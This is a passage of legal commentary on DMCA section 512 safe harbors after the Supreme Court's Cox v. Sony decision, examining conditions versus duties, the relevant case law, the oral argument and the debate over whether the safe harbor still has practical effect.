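If the plaintiff succeeds, the provider must show that it qualifies for the safe harbor. A hosting provider, for example, must show that it stored the material at a user's direction and had reasonably implemented a repeat-infringer policy. IP Update's *Vimeo’s Fleeting Interaction With Videos Doesn’t Negate Safe Harbor Protections* recounts a 2016 Second Circuit ruling that once the provider has met this initial burden, the copyright owner must prove that the provider knew or was aware of the infringing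 content, so the provider does not have to prove that no employee noticed it.

That ruling came in a long dispute between the video site Vimeo and record companies affiliated with EMI. In 2008 EMI demanded that Vimeo remove 173 listed videos. Vimeo removed them, and its employees mocked EMI's staff as "goofballs" in emails. EMI sued the next year. The final appeal, the Second Circuit's *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025), concerned 281 videos that users had uploaded and Vimeo employees had interacted with, for instance by commenting on them or featuring them prominently.

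For the motion that decided the case, Vimeo conceded that all 281 videos infringed, but it still won under the safe harbor. EMI could not show that it would have been obvious to Vimeo's employees that the music was unlicensed and its use not fair, or that Vimeo had the kind of control over the infringement that would have disqualified it from the safe harbor. Cox, by contrast, had lost the safe harbor but won because it was not liable in the first place.

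A defense protects a provider from a judgment for damages, not from being sued, and Vimeo's victory came more than 15 years after the suit was filed. Mondaq (2016) points out that because copyright owners have to prove what a provider knew, they are entitled to search its records for evidence, which could raise the provider's legal costs.

### Ignoring the policy and the notices

The repeat-infringer policy is a condition under this test. If a provider never adopts one, a copyright owner can sue it for infringement, but not for lacking a policy. When the Fourth Circuit found in 2018 that Cox had not carried out its policy, Cox lost the safe-harbor defense, but the court did not fine it or order it to terminate any subscriber's account.

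Takedown is also a condition. The Senate committee stated that section 512 "does not require use of the notice and take-down procedure." A hosting provider "is free to refuse" to remove material even after a copyright owner has notified it, in which case a court will decide its liability, if any, without reference to the hosting safe harbor. The Congressional Research Service took the same view after *Cox* and listed making the requirements mandatory as one change Congress could consider.

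Many careful writers nevertheless use the language of duty. In an older report, the Congressional Research Service explains that section 512 "requires" a provider to remove material after proper notice. A paper published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the DMCA as requiring providers to terminate repeat infringers. The Senate committee, discussing cached copies, referred to a "take down obligation." These uses are not necessarily mistakes, since "requires" can mean "requires of anyone who wants the benefit," as when a university requires an entrance exam. Readers therefore cannot identify a duty by vocabulary alone.

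The statute's sentence structure is a better guide. Under section 512(c), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, a provider "shall not be liable for monetary relief" for what its users store if it meets the listed conditions. Congress put the provider's actions in an "if" clause because it meant them as conditions. In section 512(h), which covers subpoenas, Congress meant to impose a duty, so it made the provider's action the main verb and wrote that the provider "shall expeditiously disclose" a user's identity.

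### What compliance is worth

A condition can still feel like a duty if failing to meet it might bankrupt the company. A simple calculation shows why, and also how the feeling can fade when the law has not imposed or repealed any duty. Let *p* be the probability of liability that the safe harbor would remove, *D* the damages, and *C* the cost of meeting the conditions. Leaving legal fees aside, and assuming that compliance does secure the safe harbor, a provider saves money by complying if

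*p* × *D* > *C*

Using figures from the *Cox* litigation, *D* is $1 billion if a court awards what the jury did, or about $7.5 million at the statutory minimum for the same 10,017 works. *C* can be estimated from the customer whose $317.63 a month one Cox employee was reluctant to give up. If Cox had terminated 1,000 customers like him, and each would otherwise have stayed for a year, it would have lost about $3.8 million in revenue. That estimate is high for the lost customers, since most households pay less and revenue is not profit, but it leaves out the cost of staff to process notices. The probabilities in the table are illustrative assumptions.

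| Situation | Probability of liability | Damages | Expected damages | Cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Cox*, award like the jury's | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $3.8 million |
| Before *Cox*, minimum award | 10% | $7.5 million | $0.75 million | $3.8 million |
| After *Cox*, award like the jury's | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million | $3.8 million |

The terminations cost less than the expected award if the chance of liability is above about 0.4 percent for a $1 billion award, or above about 51 percent for an award at the statutory minimum. So even before *Cox*, most of the pressure on access providers came from the upper end of the damages range and from multiplying a per-work award by thousands of works.

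Expected damages also understate the pressure on a provider. A 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion is worse than a certain bill for $100 million, because a company facing one such lawsuit cannot spread the risk over many, and a small provider might not survive a loss. A provider's lawyers will probably tell it that it has to terminate repeat infringers, which is sound advice even though no statute requires it to.

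*Cox* lowered *p* for access providers, but not to zero, because a provider might still encourage infringement and because, as Ochoa notes, vicarious liability formally remains as it was. The calculation also does not imply that every access provider will now stop responding to notices. On the figures in the last row, an automated warning system that cost less than $1 million would still be worth keeping if it were enough to qualify for the safe harbor, but carrying out 1,000 terminations would not be worthwhile. The result may be quite different for a hosting provider, since Ochoa thinks it still faces direct and vicarious claims that require neither knowledge nor intent.

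The same distinction clarifies Justice Sotomayor's statement in her concurrence, quoted in Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*, that Cox "is free to abandon its current policy of responding to copyright infringement." Section 512 had always left Cox free to do so, but the ruling changed the legal consequences. Corwin's remark in CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* that a provider can now "just do nothing" likewise concerns incentives. If Congress had given access providers a duty to terminate repeat infringers, with its own penalty, a ruling on contributory infringement would not have weakened that duty.

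### Parts of the DMCA that do more than create defenses

The DMCA does contain duties, in section 512 and elsewhere. The table applies the test to five provisions.

| Provision | Who must comply | Penalty for not complying | Who can enforce it | Effect of *Cox* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512(f), false notices | Senders of notices and counter-notices | Damages, costs and attorneys' fees | The user, copyright owner or provider injured | None |
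| 512(h), subpoenas | Providers that store material or link to it | Contempt of court | The copyright owner | None on the duty |
| 512(j), injunctions | A provider under a court order | Contempt of court | The copyright owner | Indirect |
| 1201, breaking digital locks | Everyone | Damages, injunctions, criminal penalties | Anyone injured; prosecutors | None |
| 1202, removing copyright information | Everyone | Damages, injunctions, criminal penalties | Anyone injured; prosecutors | None |

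Section 512(f) makes it unlawful to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice or counter-notice about whether content infringes or was removed by mistake. The injured party can recover damages only if the provider relied on the misrepresentation in removing or restoring the content. This is a true duty, but it falls on senders, not providers. *Cox* does not change it, though if hosts removed less content, there would be fewer removals to sue over.

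Section 512(h) does impose a duty on providers. A copyright owner can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena that orders a provider to identify an alleged infringer. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue it, and no judge reviews the request. The provider must then hand over the identifying information it has, whether or not it acts on the takedown notice. Giving up the safe harbor does not remove this duty, and the ordinary penalties for disobeying a subpoena apply.

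Access providers do not owe this duty for files that only pass over their connections. In 2023 Capstone Studios, a copyright owner of the film *Fall*, obtained a subpoena for the names of 29 Cox subscribers whose connections appeared to be sharing it. Cox told the subscribers, and one wrote to the court that he had not downloaded the film and had just realized that his Wi-Fi had no password. Cox gave Capstone the names of the other 28. The magistrate judge who read the letter found that the subpoena had a more basic problem, which neither the subscriber nor Capstone had raised, because Cox had only carried the data.

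On appeal, Judge Christen held for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications* (2025) that the subpoena was invalid. A request under section 512(h) must include a copy of a valid takedown notice, which must identify material for the provider to remove or disable. An access provider neither stores the film nor links to it, so nobody can send it a valid notice, and without one the clerk cannot issue a subpoena. Capstone's expert replied that Cox could block the internet addresses that offered the film, or close the ports that BitTorrent commonly uses. Christen answered that this would leave the film available to everyone except Cox's own customers. The appeals courts in Washington, D.C., and St. Louis had reached the same conclusion about such subpoenas in 2003 and 2005, in cases that the record labels' trade association brought against Verizon and Charter.

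Because section 512 treats each activity separately, a subpoena about a file a customer kept in Cox's cloud storage could well be valid. For file-sharing, a copyright owner has to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a judge for permission to identify him. Christen sympathized with Capstone's complaint that this is unworkable against thousands of people, but left the matter to Congress.

The Supreme Court's decision seven months later did not affect this duty, because a provider has to answer a valid subpoena whether or not it is liable. But the decision did make the gap in section 512(h) a bigger problem for copyright owners. Those who cannot recover from an access provider have to pursue its subscribers, and usually only the provider can identify them.

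Section 512(j), on injunctions, is harder to classify. A provider that disobeys a court order is in contempt, so an order creates a duty. But courts get the power to issue it from section 502, which lets them grant injunctions on terms they think reasonable "to prevent or restrain infringement of a copyright." Section 512(j) narrows that power when the provider qualifies for a safe harbor. The only orders a court can make against a qualifying access provider are to terminate the account of an identified subscriber who is infringing and to take reasonable steps to block a specific site outside the United States. The court has more options against a hosting provider. In either case it must consider the burden on the provider, the harm to the copyright owner, whether the order would work without blocking lawful material, and whether a less burdensome measure would work as well.

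It is not entirely clear whether a court must find that a provider infringed before issuing an injunction under section 512(j). The section applies to a provider "not subject to monetary remedies under this section," and a copyright owner could argue that this allows an order against a provider that has done nothing wrong. But the phrase probably describes a provider that would owe damages without the safe harbor, which fits the Senate committee's explanation that the limits apply to providers liable under existing law. On this reading, *Cox* matters a good deal for injunctions, although the Court did not mention them, because a court has no basis for ordering an access provider to cut off its subscribers if the provider is not liable for their infringement.

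The safe harbors do not cover sections 1201 and 1202. Section 1201 bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and supplying tools to break them. Section 1202 bans, among other things, removing information such as the names of a work's author and performers in order to help infringement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The Senate committee put statutory damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device or service, and at $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of section 1202, with up to triple damages for a repeat offender. A first criminal offense can bring a fine of $500,000 and five years in prison.

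These bans do not depend on the law of contributory infringement. Section 1201, as quoted in Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen*, leaves the "rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement" unaffected. A company that sells software for breaking the locks on films therefore cannot defend against a section 1201 claim by showing that it never induced anyone to infringe. The safe harbors would not help it either, since they limit liability only for "infringement of copyright." The bans also lend some support to Justice Thomas's point that Congress ordinarily creates liability for suppliers expressly when it wants it, because the act that created the safe harbors also expressly made suppliers of lock-breaking tools liable.

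### Notices about users who did not infringe

Suppose a film studio sends a video host 500 valid notices and the host ignores them all. Every video turns out to be lawful, because the users had licenses or were making fair use. The host has still failed a condition of the safe harbor, because that condition applies to material "claimed to be infringing," whether or not the claim is right. It therefore loses the safe harbor's protection against damages, but it owes the studio nothing, because secondary liability depends on direct infringement by the users and there was none. If takedown were a duty, the host would have breached it 500 times even though every video was lawful.

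The subscriber with the open Wi-Fi may be innocent, but if a neighbor used his connection to share *Fall*, someone did infringe. Before *Cox*, that infringement could have supported a claim against the access provider, even if a notice had led the provider to suspect the wrong person.

The video host has to decide before anyone knows which videos infringe. Suppose it thinks each of the 500 notices has a 5 percent chance of being right, and fears that a court would hold it liable for any video that did infringe. It should then expect to owe damages on 25 works, or between $18,750 and $750,000 at the ordinary statutory rates. A single video is unlikely to earn the host enough to justify the risk, so it will tend to remove all 500, including the roughly 475 it believes are lawful. The users could sue the studio under section 512(f), but only if the studio had knowingly misrepresented that the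 videos infringed.

### A promise in the user contract

A provider can also take on a duty by contract. If a music site promises its users that it will remove infringing recordings within two days of a notice, a musician with an account there might sue for breach of contract when the site leaves a stolen song online. The musician could seek compensation for the loss the breach caused, but not statutory damages. A record label with no account would usually have no contract claim, unless the contract was also meant to benefit copyright owners. The site might argue that federal copyright law displaces the contract claim, but the safe harbor would not help it, because the claim is not for infringement.

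Whether a provider has a contractual duty to act against infringement depends largely on who promised what. According to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), the Supreme Court noted in Cox's favor that its contracts prohibited infringement. That was a promise by the subscribers to Cox, and it gave Cox the right to disconnect them but did not oblige it to do so. The WIPO paper observes that providers are free to write such termination terms for any reason. Telling users about a repeat-infringer policy need not be a promise either. "We may close the accounts of repeat infringers" does not commit the provider to anything, whereas "we will remove infringing recordings within two days" probably does.

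## Whether the safe harbors presuppose liability

Section 512 gives access providers a defense if they terminate repeat infringers. Sony argued that Congress must therefore have believed that a provider that kept serving them could be liable. At the hearing in December 2025, Paul Clement, who argued for Sony and the other music companies, asked why anyone would worry about a limitation on liability "if there's no liability to limit" (Supreme Court transcript, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2025).

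### Sony's argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Congress does not enact provisions that have no effect.
2. A defense for access providers that terminate repeat infringers has an effect only if access providers that keep serving repeat infringers can be liable.
3. Therefore, access providers that keep serving repeat infringers can be liable.

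The conclusion leaves open what kind of liability the safe harbors presuppose. Sony needed it to be contributory infringement based on knowledge, because the Fourth Circuit had already rejected the vicarious claim and the case did not involve direct infringement by Cox. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, argued in its brief that Congress, when it enacted the DMCA, confirmed the earlier cases holding that someone who knowingly provides the means of infringement is a contributory infringer.

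Justice Thomas's reply that the DMCA does not itself impose such liability did not refute this argument, because Sony relied on the DMCA only as evidence. Justice Barrett asked at the hearing whether, on Sony's theory, record companies could send notices to the electric company, since nobody can download music without power. Malcolm Stewart, the government lawyer supporting Cox, said Sony would probably answer that Congress had singled out internet companies in the DMCA, that this justified inferring potential liability for them, and that no such statute existed for electric companies. Clement later told the justices that Stewart had done an excellent job of giving his answer.

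### The canon against surplusage

The premise that Congress does not enact pointless provisions rests on the canon against surplusage, under which courts try to read a statute so that every clause and word has some effect. If a town banned "bicycles and vehicles" from a park, for example, a court would hesitate to read "vehicles" as including bicycles, because the word "bicycles" would then add nothing.

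The Supreme Court has said that the canon is not an absolute rule. Legislators repeat themselves, sometimes on purpose. The town council may have listed bicycles as a precaution, because one member worried that a judge would not count them as vehicles. If so, it would be a mistake to distort the meaning of "vehicles" just to keep "bicycles" from being redundant.

Sony also had a more basic difficulty, because the canon helps a court choose between two readings of statutory text, but the rule in dispute in *Cox* was made by judges. Sony was asking the Court to choose the broader version of that rule so that a nearby statute would have more effect. Chief Justice Marshall dealt with a similar problem in 1827, in a case about which federal courts could hear the Postmaster General's lawsuits. He wrote that "a mistaken opinion of the legislature concerning the law, does not make law." He added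 that such a mistake does make law if the legislature expresses it in words capable of doing so, and he found such words in the statute before him.

Section 512 lists what a provider must do to avoid paying damages, but it does not define when a provider would owe damages for contributory infringement. So even if every member of Congress in 1998 believed that access providers were liable for serving known infringers, that belief would only be evidence of what the law was at the time.

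*Observations on Cox v. Sony* compares section 512 with the rules on library copying. The Second Circuit rejected a similar argument about those rules in 2014, when the Authors Guild claimed in its case against HathiTrust, a digital library, that they prevented libraries from also relying on fair use. The court disagreed because Congress had written into the same provision that it does not affect fair use. Section 512(l) is a comparable clause for online providers.

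### What providers feared in 1998

The other premise is that the defense has an effect only if access providers can be liable for continuing to serve repeat infringers. But in 1998 providers were at least as worried about being held liable for direct infringement.

Their fear came partly from *Playboy Enterprises v. Frena* (1993). George Frena ran a bulletin board, a computer that subscribers dialed into to exchange files. Subscribers had uploaded 170 of Playboy's photographs. Frena swore that he had not uploaded them himself and that he had removed them as soon as Playboy sued. A federal court in Florida still held him liable for direct infringement because his system had distributed and displayed the pictures, and his ignorance was no defense. Cotropia and Gibson cite *Frena* as an example of the chaos in early online copyright law, along with a 1997 Texas decision against Webbworld, a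 website that sold access to images its software had gathered from newsgroups.

The same reasoning could plausibly apply to an access provider. Network equipment copies data to pass it on, and a federal appeals court had held in 1993 that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy of it. In 1995 a Clinton administration task force concluded that it was too early to reduce the liability of any kind of online provider. An access provider could reasonably worry that it would infringe whenever a subscriber downloaded a pirated file, however strict it was with repeat infringers. Joshua Rosenkranz, who argued for Cox, told the justices that providers in the 1990s faced claims of direct liability "because you have to copy."

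The main case on the other side was *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the church, posted writings by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. He used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. The copyright owners asked Netcom to cut him off. Netcom refused, saying it could remove Erlich only by disconnecting the hundreds of other people who used the bulletin board. Cox made a similar argument thirty years later about universities and hospitals.

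Judge Whyte of the Northern District of California held that Netcom was not a direct infringer, because its computers had copied Erlich's messages automatically and direct infringement required "some element of volition or causation." Netcom was not vicariously liable either, since it charged a fixed fee and gained nothing from the infringement. But he refused to dismiss the contributory claim. If Netcom knew or should have known that Erlich was infringing, and could still have stopped the messages from spreading, a jury could find that it had materially contributed. The parties settled before a jury decided the question.

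The lawyers in *Cox* described this history differently. Clement called *Netcom* the most instructive of the early cases and told the justices that it had recognized liability for material contribution. He overstated the result, since Judge Whyte decided only that the claim could go to trial. Rosenkranz said that before the DMCA no court had ultimately held an internet provider liable. He was right about Netcom, but his statement is true only if bulletin board operators like Frena do not count as internet providers.

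Rosenkranz also said that pure access providers did not exist in 1998, because companies like AOL hosted content. This argument is less convincing. Netcom sold internet access, and the copies at issue stayed on its computers for only 11 days. In 2004, the Ninth Circuit ruled that AOL's storage of similar messages for 14 days could qualify under section 512(a), the safe harbor for access providers. The best historical evidence for Sony is therefore that, when Congress wrote section 512, there was already a case in which a company much like a modern access provider faced possible liability for continuing to serve a known infringer.

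### A statute as insurance

The evidence still does not establish Sony's conclusion, because a legislature can protect people against a liability that may never exist. Suppose a provider in 1998 thought there was a 20 percent chance that courts would follow *Frena*, a 30 percent chance that they would make providers liable only for infringement they knew about, and a 50 percent chance that they would do neither. A statute that barred damages in every case would be well worth having, and passing it would have been sensible even if the courts eventually did neither and the statute proved unnecessary.

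Rosenkranz gave essentially this explanation, saying that Congress wanted to reassure providers when the law was "really unknown." Cotropia and Gibson likewise argue that Congress wanted to give courts room to develop the law. They suggest that the safe harbor for search engines and other linking services may not have been needed, since courts applying the ordinary rules might not have held such services liable merely for linking.

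The insurance account explains why Congress protected access providers, but perhaps not why it conditioned that protection on terminating repeat infringers. Sony could say that Congress would hardly have chosen this condition unless it had in mind a provider that was liable for terminating no one.

But a condition need not match the risk that the protection covers. An insurer may require a burglar alarm before it sells a policy that also covers fire. The Congressional Research Service describes the safe harbors as part of a compromise between copyright owners, who feared widespread digital copying, and technology companies, which feared that uncertainty about liability would stifle innovation. Congress may have protected access providers from direct liability and, in exchange, asked them to act against repeat infringers because copyright owners wanted it. The condition therefore shows what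 copyright owners obtained in the bargain, but not that they could otherwise have won a lawsuit over the same conduct.

Justice Thomas could have made this reply but did not, and his description of the safe harbor made Sony's premise look more plausible than it is. Laura Heymann, a law professor who co-wrote a brief in the case, points out in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that the opinion twice suggests a provider need only terminate repeat infringers to qualify. If that were the only condition, the safe harbor would look like a defense only to a claim that the provider failed to terminate infringers. The full list of conditions, which includes rules on storing and altering data, makes more sense for a statute meant to cover several kinds of claim.

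### What Congress left to the courts

The committees that worked on the bill knew the law was unsettled and considered settling it. In May 1998 the House Judiciary Committee reported a version that would have adopted *Netcom* on direct infringement, rejected *Frena*, and made secondary liability somewhat harder to prove. Congress instead followed the Senate Judiciary Committee's approach. That committee wrote that it had decided against a "wholesale clarification" of contributory and vicarious liability. It would leave "current law in its evolving state" and create safe harbors for certain common activities.

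The Senate committee cited *Frena*, *Netcom*, and a 1997 decision about copyrighted clip art on the website of a fire-equipment trade association. The judges in *Netcom* and the clip-art case would not dismiss contributory claims against the companies that provided the internet service. So the committee knew that courts were considering contributory liability based on knowledge, but it neither endorsed nor rejected that liability.

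At oral argument, Justice Jackson and Rosenkranz disagreed about what this history implied. Jackson quoted a committee's statement that Congress wanted to "preserve strong incentives" for providers and copyright owners to cooperate. Rosenkranz answered that Congress had left the law in its evolving state because it had no idea what the liability rules would be. Jackson replied that the evolving law allowed for liability in some circumstances, and she worried that a ruling allowing none would undermine what Congress intended.

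Each was right about part of the record. The committees had both aims, since they promised providers "greater certainty" about their legal exposure in the sentence after the one Justice Jackson quoted. And a legislature that leaves a doctrine to the courts accepts that they may narrow it as well as widen it. But Rosenkranz went too far when he said in closing that Sony was inferring liability "from the blank page." The courts had decided only a few cases, but Congress had read them and knew how the courts tended to rule.

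Clement also cited the phrase "to authorize" in the 1976 Copyright Act as evidence that Congress accepted secondary liability. He further pointed to a provision in the DMCA's rules on digital locks, which he said he had found only that weekend. Under that provision, the ban on breaking locks does not enlarge or diminish vicarious or contributory liability for copyright infringement.

This evidence proves that Congress knew about the doctrines and meant to leave them in place. Justice Gorsuch accepted that, but observed that Congress still had not defined their contours. His answer seems right as far as it goes, since Congress can preserve a doctrine without specifying what a plaintiff must prove. But the evidence does weaken one theme of the majority opinion. Justice Thomas treated secondary liability as something courts should be wary of extending because Congress had not written it into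 the Copyright Act, yet Congress had at least twice taken care not to disturb it.

### What section 512(l) proves

The majority relied on section 512(l). The leading appellate decision on that subsection had been *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), from the court that later ruled against Cox.

CoStar sold information about commercial property, including photographs. LoopNet ran a website where brokers posted listings, some with CoStar's photographs. A LoopNet employee glanced at each photograph before it went online to check that it showed commercial property and bore no obvious sign that someone else owned the copyright. CoStar sued, and the appeal concerned whether LoopNet had infringed directly. CoStar argued that Congress had replaced the *Netcom* rule with the safe harbors, so a hosting provider that did not qualify for one could no longer argue that it had merely stored what its users uploaded.

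The Fourth Circuit rejected this by two votes to one. Judge Niemeyer wrote that the safe harbor was "a floor, not a ceiling, of protection." A court first decides under the ordinary rules whether the provider infringed, and considers the DMCA only if the provider did. The DMCA was therefore irrelevant to what a copyright owner must prove to establish infringement.

*CoStar* supports Justice Thomas's view that the safe harbors only create defenses. It supports his test for contributory infringement much less, because the appeal concerned direct infringement and the judges did not consider a provider that knowingly keeps serving an infringer. Twenty years later, the same court held Cox liable and saw no conflict with *CoStar*.

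Section 512(l) has the same limit. It disproves the claim that every provider outside the safe harbor is liable, because such a provider can still show that it did not infringe. But Sony needed only the claim that some of these providers are liable, including those that knowingly serve repeat infringers, and section 512(l) is compatible with that claim. Congress would have had little reason to preserve these providers' defenses if no provider outside the safe harbor was ever at risk of liability.

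Rosenkranz overstated section 512(l) at the hearing. He told the justices that failing to satisfy a safe harbor shall not adversely bear "on liability," but in the wording Ochoa quotes, the failure shall not bear adversely on "the consideration of a defense." Congress barred courts from treating a lost safe harbor as proof of infringement, but not from considering section 512 when they decide what contributory infringement means.

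The Court was right that section 512 does not make anyone liable for serving repeat infringers. It was also entitled to reject Sony's inference, but section 512(l) was not a sufficient reason. A better reason was that Congress was protecting providers against several possible rulings and deliberately left the courts to choose among them. That reason would not have settled which ruling the Court should choose in 2026.

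### How the conditions turned into liability rules

If the safe harbors never defined liability, the widespread belief that providers had to follow them needs an explanation. Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson proposed one in a 2020 article, *Convergence and Conflation in Online Copyright*, arguing that courts had confused the conditions of the safe harbors with the rules on who is liable. In their response to the ruling, they write that lower courts had made this mistake with access providers such as Cox in ways that Congress never contemplated, and that the resulting theories had no coherent basis. They had an interest in the outcome, since they had filed a brief in September 2025, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2024).

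The confusion could easily arise when a copyright owner sends notices to an access provider and the provider does not terminate the subscribers. The provider loses the safe harbor because it has not carried out a repeat-infringer policy. The copyright owner then argues that the same notices prove knowledge and that the same failure to terminate is a material contribution. The provider has to terminate repeat infringers both to keep its defense and to avoid liability in the first place, so in practice the condition has become a rule of conduct.

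For hosting providers, the liability rules and the safe harbor conditions may have converged for a better reason. Ochoa notes that Congress made the safe harbors for hosting and linking depend on the absence of facts that might otherwise make the provider liable, such as knowledge of infringing material. The two sets of rules were therefore similar from the start, and the Napster and Amazon rulings made them more so. Cotropia and Gibson themselves say that the resulting liability standard "dovetailed neatly" with the hosting safe harbor.

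Their charge against the courts is harder to sustain in Cox's case. The Fourth Circuit based liability on the *Gershwin* test, not on the lost safe harbor, and Judge Whyte had applied that test to Netcom three years before the safe harbors existed. Even if the Fourth Circuit applied the test badly, or the test was too broad, it does not follow that the judges took it from the DMCA. The conflation thesis probably better explains how providers and copyright owners came to think about their obligations. Even Rosenkranz told Justice Sotomayor that the DMCA "does purport to require termination," before clarifying that he meant the safe harbor.

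### The concessions at the hearing

The justices knew before they ruled that a victory for Cox would leave access providers with little reason to seek the safe harbor. Justice Barrett asked Rosenkranz what incentive Cox would have to send warnings to subscribers if it won. He said Cox was a good corporate citizen and did many things the law did not require. She asked whether Cox would face any future liability risk, and he agreed that it would not.

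Justice Kagan pointed out that under Rosenkranz's theory, Cox could be the worst corporate citizen of all time and still not be liable. She asked what the safe harbor would then mean, since "it would seem to do nothing." Rosenkranz answered by pointing to the uncertainty in 1998. Kagan accepted that, but asked whether the safe harbor would do anything at all once the Court adopted his rule. He briefly tried to explain that this would be the effect of a ruling a generation later, then said, "Yes, I agree."

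Clement called the concession by Cox's lawyer remarkably candid and used it to argue that Cox's position was extreme. But the concession was broader than necessary. The exchange was about access providers and contributory infringement, and a lawyer for one access provider cannot give up hosting providers' defenses. Stewart saw no plausible theory of direct liability against Cox, but he told the justices later that morning that a platform such as YouTube might be directly liable for infringing videos whether or not it wanted to infringe. If he is right, the safe harbor would still be useful to such a platform.

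### The Solicitor General's position

The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, filed a brief in May 2025 urging the Court to take the case and another in September supporting Cox. Corwin, writing on CircleID, quotes the government as arguing that contributory infringement requires "culpable intent" and that the safe harbor limits providers' exposure to secondary liability. The government saw no contradiction between describing the safe harbor this way and asking for a rule that would remove most of that exposure.

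When Justice Sotomayor asked why access providers would bother to help copyright owners, Stewart conceded that they might not, and that "not much economic incentive would be left," but he questioned whether this was bad. If a jury found that someone had repeatedly infringed copyrights online, he said, a court could award damages but probably could not permanently ban that person from the internet. He thought it odd to push access providers into imposing a similar ban. Notice and takedown was a more precise remedy, he said, because it removed only the infringing material.

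In a point the majority missed, Ochoa also notes that Congress did not apply notice and takedown to access providers, which implies that it wanted to treat them differently from companies that host, cache or link to material. Sony's attempt to make Cox liable by sending it thousands of notices disregarded that distinction. If a court may infer liability from what Congress must have assumed, as Sony argued, it may also infer that Congress did not expect notices to have the same effect on every provider.

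But Stewart's argument does not quite fit the statute. Congress conditioned access providers' protection on terminating repeat infringers, and in section 512(j) it let courts order a qualifying access provider to terminate an infringing subscriber's account. Congress evidently thought that losing an account was not too harsh a penalty for some infringers. Losing an account is also milder than a lifetime ban from the internet, at least for a customer who can sign up with another provider.

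### Justice Sotomayor's incentive argument

Justice Sotomayor's concurrence contains a better version of Sony's argument. She inferred from the *Betamax* and *Grokster* opinions, not from the existence of a defense, that courts could hold a provider liable for aiding and abetting infringement. She then treated Section 512 as a reason not to abolish that liability. Congress had used the risk of being sued to persuade providers to act against infringement, and abolishing the liability would remove that incentive.

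In passages that CircleID quotes, she wrote that the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." In her view, access providers no longer faced "any realistic probability" of secondary liability, whatever they knew and whether or not they acted on it, and could sell a connection to every infringer who wanted one. She cited Rosenkranz's concession to Justice Kagan and added that Congress did not enact the safe harbor so that the Court could "eviscerate it."

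Her argument avoids the objection that a defense cannot create liability. It also fits the committee reports, which describe incentives as one of the purposes of section 512. Judges developing a rule of their own making can reasonably consider the effect on a statute that Congress built around it. The majority gave no reason for disregarding that effect. Justice Kavanaugh had suggested one at the hearing, that courts should read unwritten rights to sue narrowly and leave policy disputes to Congress. That reasoning holds only if a narrow rule leaves Congress's policy alone, and Justice Sotomayor objected that it did not.

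The objection that the old incentives were too strong has more force. Rosenkranz argued that with liability of up to $150,000 per work, an access provider would want to cut off an accused subscriber at the first notice. The safe harbor offered little reassurance, since a jury would decide afterwards whether the provider had acted reasonably. He said that of the 49 Cox subscribers with more than 100 notices, only one was a single-family home. Most of the others were businesses, institutions and apartment buildings. Justice Alito asked what a university with 50,000 students was supposed to do. Clement proposed that the provider have a conversation with the university, which Alito did not find workable.

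Clement replied that Cox had never put those figures into evidence, and that 95 percent of the roughly 57,000 subscribers in the case were residential. Both sets of figures could be correct, because a university collects far more notices than a family but there are far more families. A provider that terminated only the accounts with the most notices would therefore disconnect the largest groups of innocent people first. Clement thought the safe harbor was flexible enough to let providers treat such accounts differently, and was willing to accept a liability rule that left regional internet providers out.

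Justice Kagan raised a different problem with Sony's rule. If liability depended on knowledge, Cox's best response might be to stop reading notices. Clement answered that courts would treat this as willful blindness. Under a 2011 patent decision that Ochoa describes, a company is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider that threw away thousands of notices could well meet that definition. Still, the threat of liability did not always get providers to act on notices. Clement told the justices that Grande, another internet provider the music companies had sued, had done nothing with the notices it received, even though lower courts were still applying the *Gershwin* test at the time.

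The weakest point in Justice Sotomayor's argument is her own test. She would have excused Cox because a notice about a household does not show which person in it infringed. Almost every notice to an access provider has that limitation, so her rule would rarely make a provider liable either, and providers would have nearly as little incentive to terminate subscribers as under the majority's rule. Corwin's conclusion that she undermined her own argument is a little too strong, because her rule would at least deter a provider from signing up a customer who said he meant to pirate music. But if Congress needed a realistic threat of liability to make access providers act on ordinary notices, her rule would not have created one.

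## The argument that the safe harbor has no practical effect

A week after the ruling, Moreno (2026), in *Justices' Cox Decision Fuels Debate Over DMCA's Relevance*, reported a dispute over how much the safe harbor still mattered. Philip Corwin soon took one of the firmest positions, arguing in a CircleID post and a longer attached article that the Supreme Court stripped the safe harbor "of all practical effect." Corwin is a lawyer who was policy counsel at Verisign, which runs the .com domain registry, from 2018 to 2026. He considers the DMCA a flawed product of the web's earliest days, thinks it is probably good that Congress will not repair it, and does not write as an ally of copyright owners.

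### Corwin's premises

Corwin does not set out his argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The safe harbor protects providers against contributory liability.
2. Since *Cox*, a provider avoids contributory liability as long as it does not induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it.
3. Avoiding those two things asks less of a provider than the safe harbor's conditions do.
4. Therefore, no provider needs the safe harbor.

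Corwin states the *Cox* rule a little too strictly. He writes that a provider must avoid "building in features that facilitate infringement," but the Court's test is whether the service has substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Public links on a cloud storage service make infringement easier, but the service is not tailored to infringement, because people also use the links to share their own photographs and documents. This correction helps his argument, since it leaves providers with even less to avoid.

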